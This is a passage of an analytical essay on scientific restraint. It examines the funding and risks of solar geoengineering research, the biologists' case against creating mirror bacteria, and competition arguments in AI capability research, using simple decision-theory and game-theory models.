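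The five outdoor projects get about £24.5 million of the £45 million, and the five on governance and ethics get about £2.8 million, or 6%. Catriona McKinnon, a political theorist at the University of Exeter, put the governance and ethics share at 4.7% and called the balance worrying. Research in philosophy costs less than Arctic fieldwork, so the percentage alone is weak evidence that the balance is wrong. Her stronger objection is that the governance projects mostly study public engagement and communication, and leave out harder questions about justice, security and law.

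The table combines the sums in SRM360's list with the progress that ARIA's *Exploring Climate Cooling* reports:

| Experiment | Funding | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Thickening Arctic sea ice in Canada by pumping seawater on top of it | £9.9 million | Running since January, first season complete |
| Brightening clouds over the Great Barrier Reef with sea spray | £1 million, possibly £5 million | Continues earlier Australian work, with more outdoor tests planned |
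| Brightening clouds in the UK with sea spray | £6.1 million | No outdoor tests before 2028, and only with further funding |
| Charging droplets in a patch of British fog with small drones | £2 million | Equipment tests in winter 2026, experiment in winter 2027 if approved |
| Exposing milligrams of mineral dust to the stratosphere | £5.5 million | Site not yet chosen |

None of these experiments will release particles into the stratosphere. A glider will carry the mineral dust up in a container and bring it back for study. Before an experiment starts, independent experts assess its environmental impact, the team consults local people, and an oversight committee reviews the plan. The committee can criticize ARIA publicly but cannot withhold the money.

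### Who pays for the field

In *Who Funds and Who Pays*, a 2026 study for Germany's Heinrich Böll Foundation, Sanborn and Sapinski traced at least $128 million in funding for solar geoengineering between 2020 and 2025. The annual total rose from under $6 million to over $60 million. The foundation firmly opposes solar geoengineering. The study's preface calls for this funding to end, and the foundation has given money to organizations that do critical work on geoengineering. But Sanborn and Sapinski used public records and acknowledge that only 13 of the 43 funders they found had published any amounts. They think the true total is probably three or four times higher.

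The published figures don't support their claim that the largest portion of the funding comes from the technology sector. More than half of the 33 foundations and investment firms on their list have fortunes from technology behind them, but governments account for about $77 million of the known money, or roughly 60%, including $56 million from ARIA. Two hedge-fund founders set up the Quadrature Climate Foundation, the largest private funder with published figures, which gave about $36 million. The claim could still be true, because most private funders keep their amounts secret.

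The study also suggests that technology billionaires support the field to protect their businesses from rapid cuts in emissions, though it acknowledges in a footnote that its data cannot establish what funders intend. Some funders have been clear about what they expect the research to find. Chris Sacca, a technology investor, said in 2023 that humanity had no chance of survival "unless you reflect back sunlight." A funder who believes this may lose interest in a project that starts to show otherwise. Outsiders might never know, because private funders don't have to explain why they stopped funding it.

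The study's data end in September 2025, a month before Sacca's firm led a $60 million investment in Stardust Solutions, a startup based near Tel Aviv. Young (2026) reports in *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* that the company has raised $75 million in total and wants to sell its technology to governments. Talati wrote in December 2025 that Stardust, which is developing its own reflective particle, had published no peer-reviewed research and had no outside oversight. The newsletter *Solar Geoengineering in 2025* reported that the company planned airborne experiments for April 2026 and hoped for deployment by the end of the decade. A finding that solar geoengineering is a bad idea could ruin Stardust, but ARIA could call its programme a success if it reached that conclusion.

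### Why more information seems always worth having

ARIA's oversight committee wrote in ARIA's *A note on the announcement of Exploring Climate Cooling R&D Creators* (2025) that "any decision, whether to develop, use or ban" solar geoengineering, should rest on as much information as possible. ARIA doesn't claim that the world should use the technology. The committee's argument is the familiar one that we need the knowledge in any case, which is attractive because both supporters and opponents of the technology seem able to accept it.

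There is also a simple mathematical argument behind it. Suppose a government has to choose an action a without knowing which state s the world is in. Write p(s) for the probability of each state and U(a, s) for how good the outcome would be. Without research, the best it can do is pick one action for all states, which gives it

maxₐ Σₛ p(s) U(a, s)

If free research reveals the true state first, it can pick the best action for each state, and its expected value becomes

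Σₛ p(s) maxₐ U(a, s)

The second amount is never smaller than the first, because in every state the best action is at least as good as the one the government would have chosen without knowing the state. This also holds for research that leaves some doubt, since the government can ignore the findings and do what it would have done without them. Free information therefore never lowers expected value for a single rational decision-maker.

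Suppose a government is deciding whether to use solar geoengineering. In this invented example, using it is worth +40 if it works well and −60 if it disrupts the monsoons, the two outcomes are equally likely, and not using it is worth 0. Without research, using it has an expected value of −10, so the government does not use it and gets 0. If research could show for certain which outcome would occur, the government would use the technology only if it would work well, which gives an expected value of 0.5 × 40 = 20. Such research is therefore worth up to 20 to the government.

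The research has no value, however, for someone whose decision no result could change. Aarti Gupta, a professor of global environmental governance who campaigns against the technology, said in an MIT Technology Review article that the most important questions are not technical. The campaign site NoGeoingegneria reprinted the article in Italian as *SEMPRE PIÙ UFFICIALE*. If she is right that the technology cannot be governed fairly, she would reject it even if the particles worked perfectly. Better data on the particles cannot help her decide, so it is wrong to say that everyone needs the research whatever they conclude.

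### Where the argument fails

The mathematical argument assumes that the research is free, that only one party acts on the results, and that doing the research doesn't change the available options. Solar geoengineering research meets none of these conditions.

The financial cost is the smallest problem. In September 2026, Reflective, a nonprofit that funds research in the field, published a plan for finding out whether anyone could use stratospheric injection responsibly. *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*, by Reflective's chief executive (Gruener, 2026), estimates that this would take at least ten years and $370 million. Without coordination, it could take 20 years and nearly $1.4 billion, according to the MIT Technology Review article. Mike Hulme, a geographer at Cambridge, told SRM360 that ARIA's money would do far more good if spent on technologies that replace fossil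 fuels or remove carbon dioxide. That may be true, but $370 million is less than 1% of what OECD governments put into energy and environmental research in 2023 alone.

The effects on other people could be much larger. If politicians expect a technical fix, they may feel less pressure to cut emissions. Bill Gates called solar geoengineering an insurance policy in 2010 and said it could "buy us 20 or 30 years". His remark shows that some influential people already count on the technology, but it doesn't show that research has slowed any cuts. Raymond Pierrehumbert, a physicist at Oxford, told SRM360 that Britain's example would encourage less careful countries to fund the same work.

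Information can also make agreements harder to reach. Imagine two countries that know stratospheric injection would bring one of them more rain and the other a drought, but not which. Both have a reason to sign a treaty that makes the winner compensate the loser. If research tells them the answer first, the lucky country has much less reason to sign. (Research could also help a treaty along, for instance by showing that a feared drought is unlikely.)

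The hardest problem is that the research develops the technology it studies. Pierrehumbert says that ARIA's field projects develop the means of deployment and do little to answer the basic questions about harm. ARIA replies that it isn't funding research "to facilitate the deployment of such technologies". But a working spray system is useful to anyone who wants to brighten clouds, whatever its inventors intended.

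Reflective's plan, which resembles the stages of a clinical trial, shows how closely research and deployment are connected. Computer models disagree by about a factor of two on how much a given amount of sulphur would cool the planet. The first outdoor phase would release about ten tonnes of sulphur dioxide, far too little to affect the climate, and reduce that uncertainty by roughly a quarter. A larger and longer release in the second phase would bring the total reduction to about two thirds. The third phase would gradually cool the planet. Much of the information would therefore come from the larger releases, and by then scientists would also have the aircraft, instruments and experience to go further.

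Gruener's plan has a checkpoint before each larger release, where the programme should stop if the evidence is poor. These checkpoints are a safeguard while one organization controls the programme, but another government could use the published results and skip them.

### A risk of misuse in numbers

One can add these effects to the earlier example. Let V be the value of the information, C the cost of the research, and L the loss if someone misuses the technology, for instance by cooling their own region at a neighbour's expense or by starting and then suddenly stopping. Let m₀ be the probability of misuse without the research and m₁ the probability with it. The research is worth

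V − C − (m₁ − m₀)L

Take V = 20 as before, C = 1 and L = 200. The answer then depends almost entirely on how the research changes the risk of misuse:

- If it raises the risk from 5% to 10%, the research is worth 20 − 1 − 10 = 9.
- If it raises the risk from 5% to 20%, the research is worth 20 − 1 − 30 = −11, so the world would be better off not knowing.
- If it lowers the risk from 15% to 10%, perhaps because open research displaces secret work, it is worth 20 − 1 + 10 = 29.

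Less reliable research justifies less risk. If the research gives the right answer only three times in four, V falls from 20 to 7.5, and even the increase from 5% to 10% is enough to make it not worth doing. Critics also dispute the quality of the information. Hulme says that no small experiment can show that the technology is safe, and Sanborn and Sapinski argue that any experiment large enough to be informative would already be deployment. They go too far, since scientists can learn something from volcanic eruptions and the small releases in Reflective's plan. But the uncertainties that small experiments reduce best, such as how particles grow, are not the ones that worry opponents most.

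Nobody has good estimates of m₀ and m₁. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature. If so, small countries and billionaires pose less of a risk, but a large power acting in its own interest could also do great harm.

### Gardiner on arming the future

Stephen Gardiner, an American philosopher, criticized a different argument for research in a 2010 essay on "arming the future" with geoengineering. In outline, the argument goes like this:

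1. Cutting emissions is by far the best response to climate change, but governments have made little progress and probably won't soon make much more.
2. If this continues, people may one day have to choose between a climate catastrophe and geoengineering.
3. Both are bad, but geoengineering is the lesser evil.
4. People will only have that choice if scientists start serious research now.
5. So scientists should start now.

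Gardiner objects that the argument moves too quickly from a possible emergency to one particular way of preparing for it. If the present generation expects to leave its descendants in such danger, it could also pay for adaptation, plan for refugees or set up a fund to compensate those descendants. Geoengineering research is among the cheapest of these preparations and requires the least sacrifice from people now alive, so he thinks they should be suspicious of how convincing they find the argument for it. He calls this temptation to accept convenient arguments moral corruption.

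He also points out that the people who talk about a lesser evil still have a better option. Present governments can cut emissions and are deciding not to, though a future government in an emergency might have only two choices. And if political failure makes the emergency likely, it is odd to expect the same political system to run a planetary cooling scheme wisely for decades.

These objections show that the argument leaves a lot out, but they don't show that the research is wrong. A generation that owes its descendants a compensation fund may owe them the research as well. And an atmospheric chemist cannot cut the world's emissions, so she can reasonably take governments' failure to do so as given when she decides what to study. The first two steps also look stronger than they did in 2010. Symes (2026) reports in *Exploring Climate Cooling* that current policies put the world on course for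 at least 2.8 degrees of warming. But that bears only on how likely the emergency is, and a more likely emergency makes Gardiner's question about what else we owe the people who would face it more pressing.

### The campaign for a non-use agreement

In 2022 a group of academics proposed that governments sign an international non-use agreement on solar geoengineering, and hundreds of others have since supported it. Governments that joined would stop funding the technology's development, ban outdoor experiments, grant no patents on it and never deploy it. They would also oppose making it part of international climate policy. The agreement would not forbid climate research in general. The proposal's main premise is that no global system could govern such a powerful technology fairly.

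The history of SCoPEx gives the campaign some support. The Saami Council and Swedish environmental groups complained that the project had not spoken to the relevant people in Sweden and had nobody from there on its advisory committee. If a university could not organize fair consultation for a balloon test, governments will find it much harder to do so for the whole planet. A ban also has a partial precedent in the de facto moratorium on large-scale geoengineering that the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed to in 2010, with an exception for small, controlled studies.

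Symes, who directs ARIA's programme, replies that without objective evidence the world may deploy these technologies with no proper deliberation, and that the risks of research must be weighed against those of 2.8 degrees of warming. A government facing deadly heatwaves might inject sulphur whether or not anyone had studied the effect on monsoons. This is m₀ in the formula, a risk the critics tend to leave out. The possibility of uninformed deployment is a good reason to study side effects, but a weaker reason to develop better sprayers.

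The other reply is that if open research is blocked, it will move elsewhere. Talati, who now sits on ARIA's oversight committee, warns that companies or militaries will do the work out of public view. This argument partly works against ending only public funding, because Stardust doesn't need public money. It is weaker against the full agreement, which would also ban private experiments and patents, at least in the countries that signed. The evidence from recent events is inconclusive. Stardust raised its $60 million five months after ARIA announced the world's largest public programme, so public research evidently doesn't keep private money out, but it's unclear whether it attracts private money.

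Scientists can sometimes agree among themselves not to build something, and many biologists have urged this for mirror bacteria, hypothetical cells made of mirror-image molecules. The geoengineering field is moving in the opposite direction. In October 2026 more than 250 people attended a summit on deliberate climate intervention in Reykjavik, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). Some politicians want bans, for mixed reasons. *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (July'2026)* (2026) counts 133 bills against solar geoengineering or weather modification in 38 American states since 2023, and three of those states have adopted bans. Talati notes that some of the public pressure comes from people who believe in chemtrails, the debunked theory that aircraft already spray chemicals to control the weather.

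Funders can support some kinds of this research and not others, because some raise the risk of misuse much less. The European Union has invited bids for €35 million of work on how to detect solar geoengineering and trace who is doing it, according to Mathur (2026), in *Why blocking sunlight to cool Earth is becoming a global policy concern*. A government that could identify a secret release would be better able to stop it, without needing to know how to make more effective particles. Even people who have ruled out using the technology therefore have a reason to want this research.

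## The case against creating mirror bacteria

Several biologists who once hoped to build mirror bacteria now argue that nobody should. They changed their minds long before anyone could build one, and even their main critics don't defend creating them.

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life almost always uses only one form of each, such as left-handed amino acids in proteins and right-handed building blocks in DNA. In a mirror bacterium, all these molecules would have the opposite form. Evolution works in small steps and can't reverse them all at once, so such an organism could only come from a laboratory. Chemists already make individual mirror molecules, some of which are promising drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

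### Why scientists wanted to make them

In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia for four days to find exciting, high-risk ideas for the National Science Foundation to fund. Stephen Ornes's *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* reports that mirror bacteria emerged as a compelling candidate. The foundation then funded a project to design, build and "safely deploy" mirror cells. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) puts the grant at $4 million, while Asimov Press's *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* puts it at $3 million. Chinese and European public funders supported related work.

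Curiosity was one reason scientists wanted to create mirror bacteria. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, told Zimmer (2024) that a mirror cell would be "a second tree of life" and called the idea "inherently incredibly cool". Scientists also hoped to use mirror bacteria to make mirror proteins for medicine, as they already use ordinary bacteria to make ordinary ones.

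In 1992 a group of scientists warned that anyone who wanted to make mirror life should first consider the dangers in detail, but for three decades nobody did so thoroughly. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with threats to humanity, began funding the biologist Kevin Esvelt to study biosecurity questions that included mirror life, because it wanted to prevent catastrophes. That same year, another funder paid for work towards a mirror cell because the work was exciting. Ornes recounts that in February 2022 Esvelt took his worries to David Relman, a microbiologist, hoping to hear that he had missed something, but Relman was troubled.

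### The argument in *Science*

In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries published their conclusions. The article by Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), *Confronting risks of mirror life*, came with a technical report of 299 pages. In outline, they argue as follows:

1. Immune systems and natural predators recognize bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, so mirror bacteria might evade many of them. They could then infect people, animals and plants, and spread through ecosystems.
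2. The harm could be irreversible, because nobody could deploy drugs or other countermeasures across whole ecosystems.
3. Containment would not be reliable. Laboratories have accidents, and once a version with safeguards existed, someone else could make one without them.
4. The foreseeable benefits are small, since there are other ways to make the same mirror molecules.
5. So nobody should create mirror bacteria, even with safeguards, unless compelling evidence shows that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

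"Confronting risks of mirror life" recommends that research aimed at creating mirror bacteria "not be permitted" and that funders say publicly that they won't support it. It also calls for preventing the production of a few components that would bring someone close to a complete mirror cell. It asks for no new restrictions on other research into mirror molecules and supports continuing most research on synthetic cells.

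### The values behind the argument

Adamala and colleagues say outright that such limited benefits cannot justify the risks, which is a value judgment. They also attach a condition to their conclusion, so readers know what would change it. In The Scientist's article *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, Adamala and John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute describe themselves as "passionate defenders" of research with as few limits on curiosity as possible, but they call mirror bacteria an exception. The argument is more open than the Leopoldina's statement about the lockdown because a reader who disagrees can see which step to reject.

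Rudner's point about how much evidence to demand also applies here, though the article leaves this reasoning implicit. Suppose mirror bacteria would bring benefits of value B that nothing else could provide, and a catastrophe would do harm L. Creating them is then worthwhile only if the probability of catastrophe is below B/L. If the catastrophe would be a million times as bad as the benefits are good, the probability must be below one in a million. Someone who is 99.9% sure that mirror bacteria are harmless should still oppose making them, because the expected harm would be a thousand times the expected benefit. The burden of proof therefore falls on the people who want to make them, but only if one accepts roughly these weights.

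The value of curiosity gets little discussion. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) states that mirror life offers few foreseeable benefits "beyond satisfying scientific curiosity and technical ambitions". Curiosity is also the main reason for CERN's next collider. One can consistently support the collider and oppose mirror bacteria, because a disappointing collider wastes money, while an escaped bacterium could kill people who never agreed to the experiment. That objection is to the danger, and it would be wrong to treat the curiosity as worthless. Nobody can foresee all the benefits of basic research, as Bush would have added, but an unforeseen benefit would have to be extraordinary to outweigh the harm that Adamala and colleagues fear.

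### Meetings, statements and funding rules

The Science article said a series of discussions would follow, and scientists met in Paris, Manchester and Washington during 2025. At the Spirit of Asilomar conference that year, researchers, funders and policymakers signed an entreaty against creating mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks", according to some of the signatories writing in Think Global Health. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium.

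Official bodies have mostly accepted the distinction between molecules and organisms. The Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025) contains notes from a discussion that Britain's chief scientific adviser held with experts in January 2025. The participants wanted guidelines to prevent the creation of mirror organisms that can replicate, but thought that ending all research on mirror life would deprive Britain of useful medicines and materials. The notes are not government policy. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life*, a brief for the Secretary-General, rated the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as extraordinarily high. It proposed a global forum to define "red lines".

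According to Ireland, several American funders have confirmed that they won't support research aimed at creating mirror life. One of them, Renaissance Philanthropy, published a statement in November 2025 headed "Why We Won’t Fund Research Towards the Creation of Mirror Organisms". Two British funders have policies that don't rule it out. UKRI's *Policy statement on biological and biomedical research with potential misuse risk*, from the country's main public research funder, lists mirror organisms among its examples of risky research. But it says that declaring such a risk "will not prejudice funding decisions" and that UKRI will fund research with appropriate safeguards. Wellcome's *Biosafety, biosecurity and research misuse policy*, from a large medical charity, also requires applicants to manage the risks.

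The British rules conflict with the Science article, which concludes that no safeguard is good enough. A proposal to build a mirror bacterium would probably still fail under UKRI's policy, because applicants have to show that the benefits significantly outweigh the risks and that they have considered safer alternatives. But the decision would fall to whichever reviewers got the application. If UKRI explicitly refused to fund such projects, the question would be settled in advance and researchers would know not to prepare for them.

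Ireland reports that no major scientific body had adopted a moratorium by February 2026. This disappointed Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, who considers a ban on research that leads directly to mirror life "completely uncontroversial as a starting point". In October 2026, after another international conference in Singapore, The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* was still calling for global rules. So far the restraint consists of public commitments and some funders' policies.

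### Why the field could hold back

These scientists gave up unusually little by holding back. Most experts think mirror life is between one and three decades away, so nobody had to abandon a nearly finished organism. Adamala and colleagues expect that creating one would take large investments and major technical advances, so only a few groups could attempt it. The agreement of 38 prominent scientists would matter much less if any student could do it with simple equipment.

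The sums were also small. A grant of $3 million or $4 million matters to the laboratories that receive it, but Stardust has raised about 20 times as much for its reflective particles. No company makes money from mirror bacteria, and those interested in the field want mirror molecules, which they can keep developing.

Most researchers mainly had to give up the distant goal of creating mirror bacteria, and could keep their skills, equipment and much of their subject. Changing direction is usually more expensive, as at NIH. Under the proposed non-use agreement on solar geoengineering, someone who builds spray systems for a living would have to find other work.

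Scientists can also investigate the danger without creating it, which is harder in solar geoengineering. Adamala and colleagues say that researchers could study how immune systems respond to mirror molecules without making a mirror bacterium or its key components. Fady's institute has listed questions for this research and is supporting the work with grants. But the experts at the British meeting thought that many of the risks would remain unknown unless mirror life existed.

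It probably helped that the warning came from inside the field. Adamala and Michael Kay, a biochemist at the University of Utah, had both wanted to help create mirror life, so nobody could accuse them of being biased against the research. A bacterium that infects everyone also gives no country an obvious advantage in making it first, which weakens the argument that someone else will do it.

All these conditions held at once, so we can't tell from this case which were necessary. Mirror bacteria are still a long way off, which made it easy for scientists to give up the goal but also gives governments a reason to put off legislation. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe, a policy research institute, told Ireland that many of the people she consults think it is too early to act, and she asks how they will know when it no longer is.

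### Is the danger too speculative?

Nobody has seen a mirror bacterium, and Asimov Press notes that the words "may" and "possible" appear hundreds of times in the technical report. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, said that mirror bacteria would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. The British experts said that the mismatch with natural molecules might help a mirror bacterium hide from the immune system but also make it worse at causing disease. They didn't know which effect would be larger.

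Adamala and colleagues reply that most of them were sceptical at first too. They call their analysis "necessarily uncertain" and invite evidence against it. Given the B/L calculation, doubts like Ellington's would justify building the organism only if they amounted to near certainty that the danger is not real. Such doubts are a better reason to do the safe experiments on immunity soon, which could show that the concern is exaggerated.

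Zhu (2025), a biologist at Westlake University in China who works on mirror molecules, makes the most thorough objection in a *Nature* comment, "Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?" He argues that if the distant possibility of mirror bacteria justified moratoria on basic research, the same reasoning would justify restrictions across chemistry, physics and computer science. He thinks it would have been premature to ban alternating current long before cities had electricity.

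Zhu is right that multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss can be used against almost anything. But the case against mirror bacteria also depends on the benefits, B, being small. Electricity had huge benefits, its accidents were local, and people could have switched it off. Few research goals combine a specific route to irreversible global harm with benefits that are mostly available by other means. If others do, Zhu's comparison seems like a reason to be equally careful with them.

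### Where to draw the line

Zhu also worries about losing useful chemistry. Mirror molecules might serve as long-lasting drugs, calorie-free sweeteners, durable data storage or enzymes that break down plastic. Nearly all the benefits he lists come from mirror molecules, which Adamala and colleagues would not restrict, so the two sides hardly disagree up to this point. Zhu says it should be uncontroversial to prohibit anything that could endanger human health or the environment.

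Scientists disagree about components that are useful in themselves but are also a step toward building a mirror cell. The standard example is a mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machinery that cells use to make proteins. Zhu thinks it would probably speed up drug discovery drastically. WHO reports that some scientists consider it a red line. Fady would prefer that nobody made one, but could accept it if its makers never put it into an organism or a synthetic cell.

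Evans, Callender and colleagues (2025), in *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, propose a compromise in which researchers stop at set points and decide whether to go further. Two of the five, Neal Devaraj and Farren Isaacs, had signed the Science article. The group agrees that nobody should create mirror bacteria, but complains, in slides for a National Academies workshop, that the article didn't say which precursor technologies to allow. Their compromise avoids banning a drug technology because of what it might lead to in 20 years. Its weakness is that each next step will look small, and the people deciding will have more invested in taking it each time.

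Zhu suggests a single main checkpoint, the first time anyone assembles an ordinary self-replicating cell from its parts. He expects there would still be time to write rules then, because a mirror cell would be much harder to make. In the RAND study *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026), Kalra, Crawford and colleagues reject such adaptive governance because they see few reliable warning signs, and because it may already be too late to act by the first successful experiment. The disagreement is partly about timing. If the checkpoint comes eight years before a mirror cell is possible, Zhu's plan works if a treaty takes five years but not if it takes ten. Nobody knows either number, which favours starting on slow measures such as treaties now, even if they only take effect at the checkpoint.

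### People who don't accept the restraint

A reply to Evans and colleagues in *A Firebreak for Mirror Life* (*Issues in Science and Technology*) objects that their procedure suits legitimate researchers but neglects people who would deliberately cause a catastrophe. The notes from the British meeting concede that bad actors could ignore any international agreement. Kalra and colleagues add that others might also create mirror life, including scientists who reject the warnings and governments that believe they could control it as a weapon.

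Adamala and colleagues want anyone who tries to create mirror bacteria to face several difficult, expensive and slow steps, an approach that does not rely on everyone agreeing to hold back. Restraint by the best-funded laboratories helps even if a malicious group ignores it, because such a group would probably need advances those laboratories had published. This protection weakens as ordinary biology progresses. Writers in Think Global Health therefore want laws as well as self-restraint, and doubt that anyone could stop a motivated attacker once the technology was feasible.

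Kalra and colleagues recommend that the United States work with China in particular, and commit to not developing mirror life even if it suspects another country of doing so. They argue that secrecy or rivalry could provoke the competition everyone should want to avoid. Their advice is easier to follow with mirror life than with most weapons, because a country's own mirror bacteria would not defend it against another country's.

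### Whether it would have happened anyway

Kay told Salon (2025) that the creation of mirror bacteria was conditional: "inevitably, this would be done unless we make a conscious decision to regulate it". The technical report likewise warned that well-intentioned research would probably lead to mirror life by default if nobody raised serious concerns. Both forecasts describe what happens without a decision, which makes them more precise than the common claim that whatever can be researched will be. Neither implies that a decision would be useless.

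After people raised concerns, scientists who had public money for mirror cells gave up trying to make them, and funders who had found the goal exciting scaled back or abandoned the projects. Ireland reports that the article's authors believe nobody is now actively trying to build mirror bacteria. Kalra and colleagues write that some laboratories have stated the goal of a viable mirror cell, but don't make clear whether any still pursue it. The decisions to scale back or stop are good evidence that a field doesn't have to take its next step.

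The restraint so far is much weaker evidence against the claim that someone will do the research eventually. Nobody can make a mirror bacterium yet, so we would expect two years without one whether or not the restraint was working. The real test of that restraint will come if the work becomes cheap or profitable. Glass said in Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* that he can imagine a future drug company promising to build mirror life that is "completely safe" and asking the public to trust its containment.

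## AI capability research and the argument from competition

In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum asked his own field to leave some research undone. Weizenbaum, who had written ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist, gave speech recognition as an example of an application that researchers ought to avoid. At the time, ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, was paying several groups to make computers understand speech.

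### Weizenbaum and McCarthy

A lecture slide from the University of St Andrews lists Weizenbaum's objections to listening machines: they might cost too much even for a large hospital, the Navy might use them to control ships by voice, and they could monitor telephone calls. He also attacked the belief that technology is inevitable, because that belief relieves people of responsibility for what they build. The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I* quotes him as writing that scientists must "learn to say 'No!'"

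John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory, reviewed the book harshly. In a March draft, McCarthy (1976) took it as support for writers who think the scientific worldview is morally wrong. He also accused Weizenbaum of claiming that the Defense Department funded speech research to listen to telephone calls. Weizenbaum (1976) denied this in *A Response to John McCarthy*. He had written that the sponsor saw the project as a step toward an automated battlefield, and separately that governments and other large organizations would use speech recognition for snooping once they had it. As evidence he cited a 1975 newspaper report that the National Security Agency was intercepting nearly all cable and telex messages leaving the country. He thought the agency left out telephone calls only because its computers couldn't yet understand speech.

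McCarthy answered two days later in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976). He offered to debate whether ARPA's speech research was immoral, but wanted to leave out whether the Defense Department was good or bad. That would have excluded most of their disagreement from the debate. Weizenbaum objected to the research largely because of what its sponsor and other powerful organizations would do with it, while McCarthy thought the country had suffered because scientists had become estranged from defence.

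McCarthy's better objection was practical. Weizenbaum had called some research obscene, and McCarthy asked how a poor graduate student could be sure of avoiding it. He feared that outsiders would gain the power to approve scientific work. Weizenbaum had also written that people could instead choose safe cars, decent housing for everyone or good public transport, and McCarthy replied that this presumes a great deal about economics, taste and social justice. He was right, but ARPA's decision to fund speech recognition also rested on a judgment about what was worth having, and McCarthy didn't ask ARPA to defend it.

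Weizenbaum was badly wrong about the cost of speech recognition, which now runs on ordinary phones and is relied on by people who can't type or hear well. His concern about surveillance was better founded. The Intercept reported in 2015, based on documents Edward Snowden leaked, that the NSA was using speech recognition to turn intercepted calls into searchable text. Weizenbaum had also worried about people confiding in machines. According to The New Republic, soon after OpenAI gave ChatGPT a voice, one of the company's safety managers wrote that a conversation with it had left her feeling "heard & warm".

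Governments and companies chose to fund speech recognition for decades, so it may not have been inevitable. But so many of them were willing to pay that one laboratory's refusal to work on it would hardly have stopped it.

### What the field says it values

Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues later tried to measure what researchers in the field considered important. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), they read 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences line by line. Only 15% of the papers connected their project to a need in society, and 1% discussed possible harm. The usual justifications were performance, generalization, efficiency, novelty and similar qualities.

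These papers leave out a premise, since a more accurate method is worth having only if someone wants the task done. The omission is understandable, because someone who speeds up a general algorithm can't list everything people will use it for. The papers date from before ChatGPT, so the count is best read as a description of the field at that time. One of the two conferences began asking authors for a statement of broader impacts in 2020.

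Research priorities can now also be measured by the share of computing power, or compute, that goes to safety. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, put safety at about 6% of its research compute in one week of 2026, according to Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). In 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent systems over four years. In 2024, a group of researchers led by Yoshua Bengio called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

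The 6% figure covers one week at one company, which decided what counted as safety. Even a perfect figure would show only safety's present share, not the benefit of increasing it, and 6% may be enough if safety researchers have run out of good experiments.

### If a rival will do the work anyway

AI companies often defend capability research by saying that if they don't do it, someone else will. Suppose a piece of research would do one unit of harm a year for the next 20 years. If a laboratory abstains, there is a 0.9 probability that a rival does the same work two years later, and otherwise nobody ever does it. Abstaining then reduces the expected harm by 3.8 units, from 20 to 0.9 × 18 = 16.2. The delay accounts for 1.8 of those units, and the chance that the work is never done accounts for the other 2.

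More generally, if the harm is h a year until year T, and a rival follows after d years with probability p, abstaining prevents

h[(1 − p)T + pd]

In the example, the rival removes about four fifths of the reason to abstain. The laboratory should still abstain if doing so costs it, and everyone else it cares about, less than 3.8 units. But the result is sensitive to what one assumes about the rivals:

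- With three independent rivals, each 90% likely to do the work, the chance that nobody does it falls to 0.1%. Abstaining then buys little more than the delay, which would probably be shorter too.
- If the rival is more careless, abstaining can backfire. In the example with one rival, this happens once the rival's version does about 23% more harm per year.
- If abstaining also persuades the rival to reconsider, and the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the harm prevented rises from 3.8 units to 7.4.

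The same arithmetic applies to benefits. If there was a 90% chance that a rival would have found the same cancer drug two years later, the first laboratory adds only 19% of the drug's value over those 20 years. A company that disclaims responsibility for its models' harm because others would build them anyway can't consistently take full credit for the cures.

### Two kinds of race

The probability that a rival goes ahead isn't fixed, because the rival is making the same calculation. In the tables below, two laboratories, A and B, each choose whether to race or hold back. The first number in each cell is how good the outcome is for A, and the second is how good it is for B.

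In the first race, each laboratory most wants to win while the other holds back:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A and B each get one unit more by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. A promise to hold back is unreliable, since each has a reason to break it. A law that penalized racing by more than one unit would leave both better off.

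In the second race, each laboratory would rather see everyone hold back than win alone:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A should still race if it expects B to race, but it should hold back if it expects B to hold back. With these numbers, holding back is the better choice once A thinks B is more than 50% likely to hold back too. Mistrust can keep both racing, and inspections that let each see what the other is doing might be enough to stop them.

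The tables differ only in whether the laboratory that wins alone gets 4 or 3. Which number is right depends partly on a forecast of how dangerous the technology is and partly on how much the winner values winning. "We have to race because they are racing" is good advice in both cases, but in the second, a laboratory no longer has to race once the others stop.

### The pacing debate of 2026

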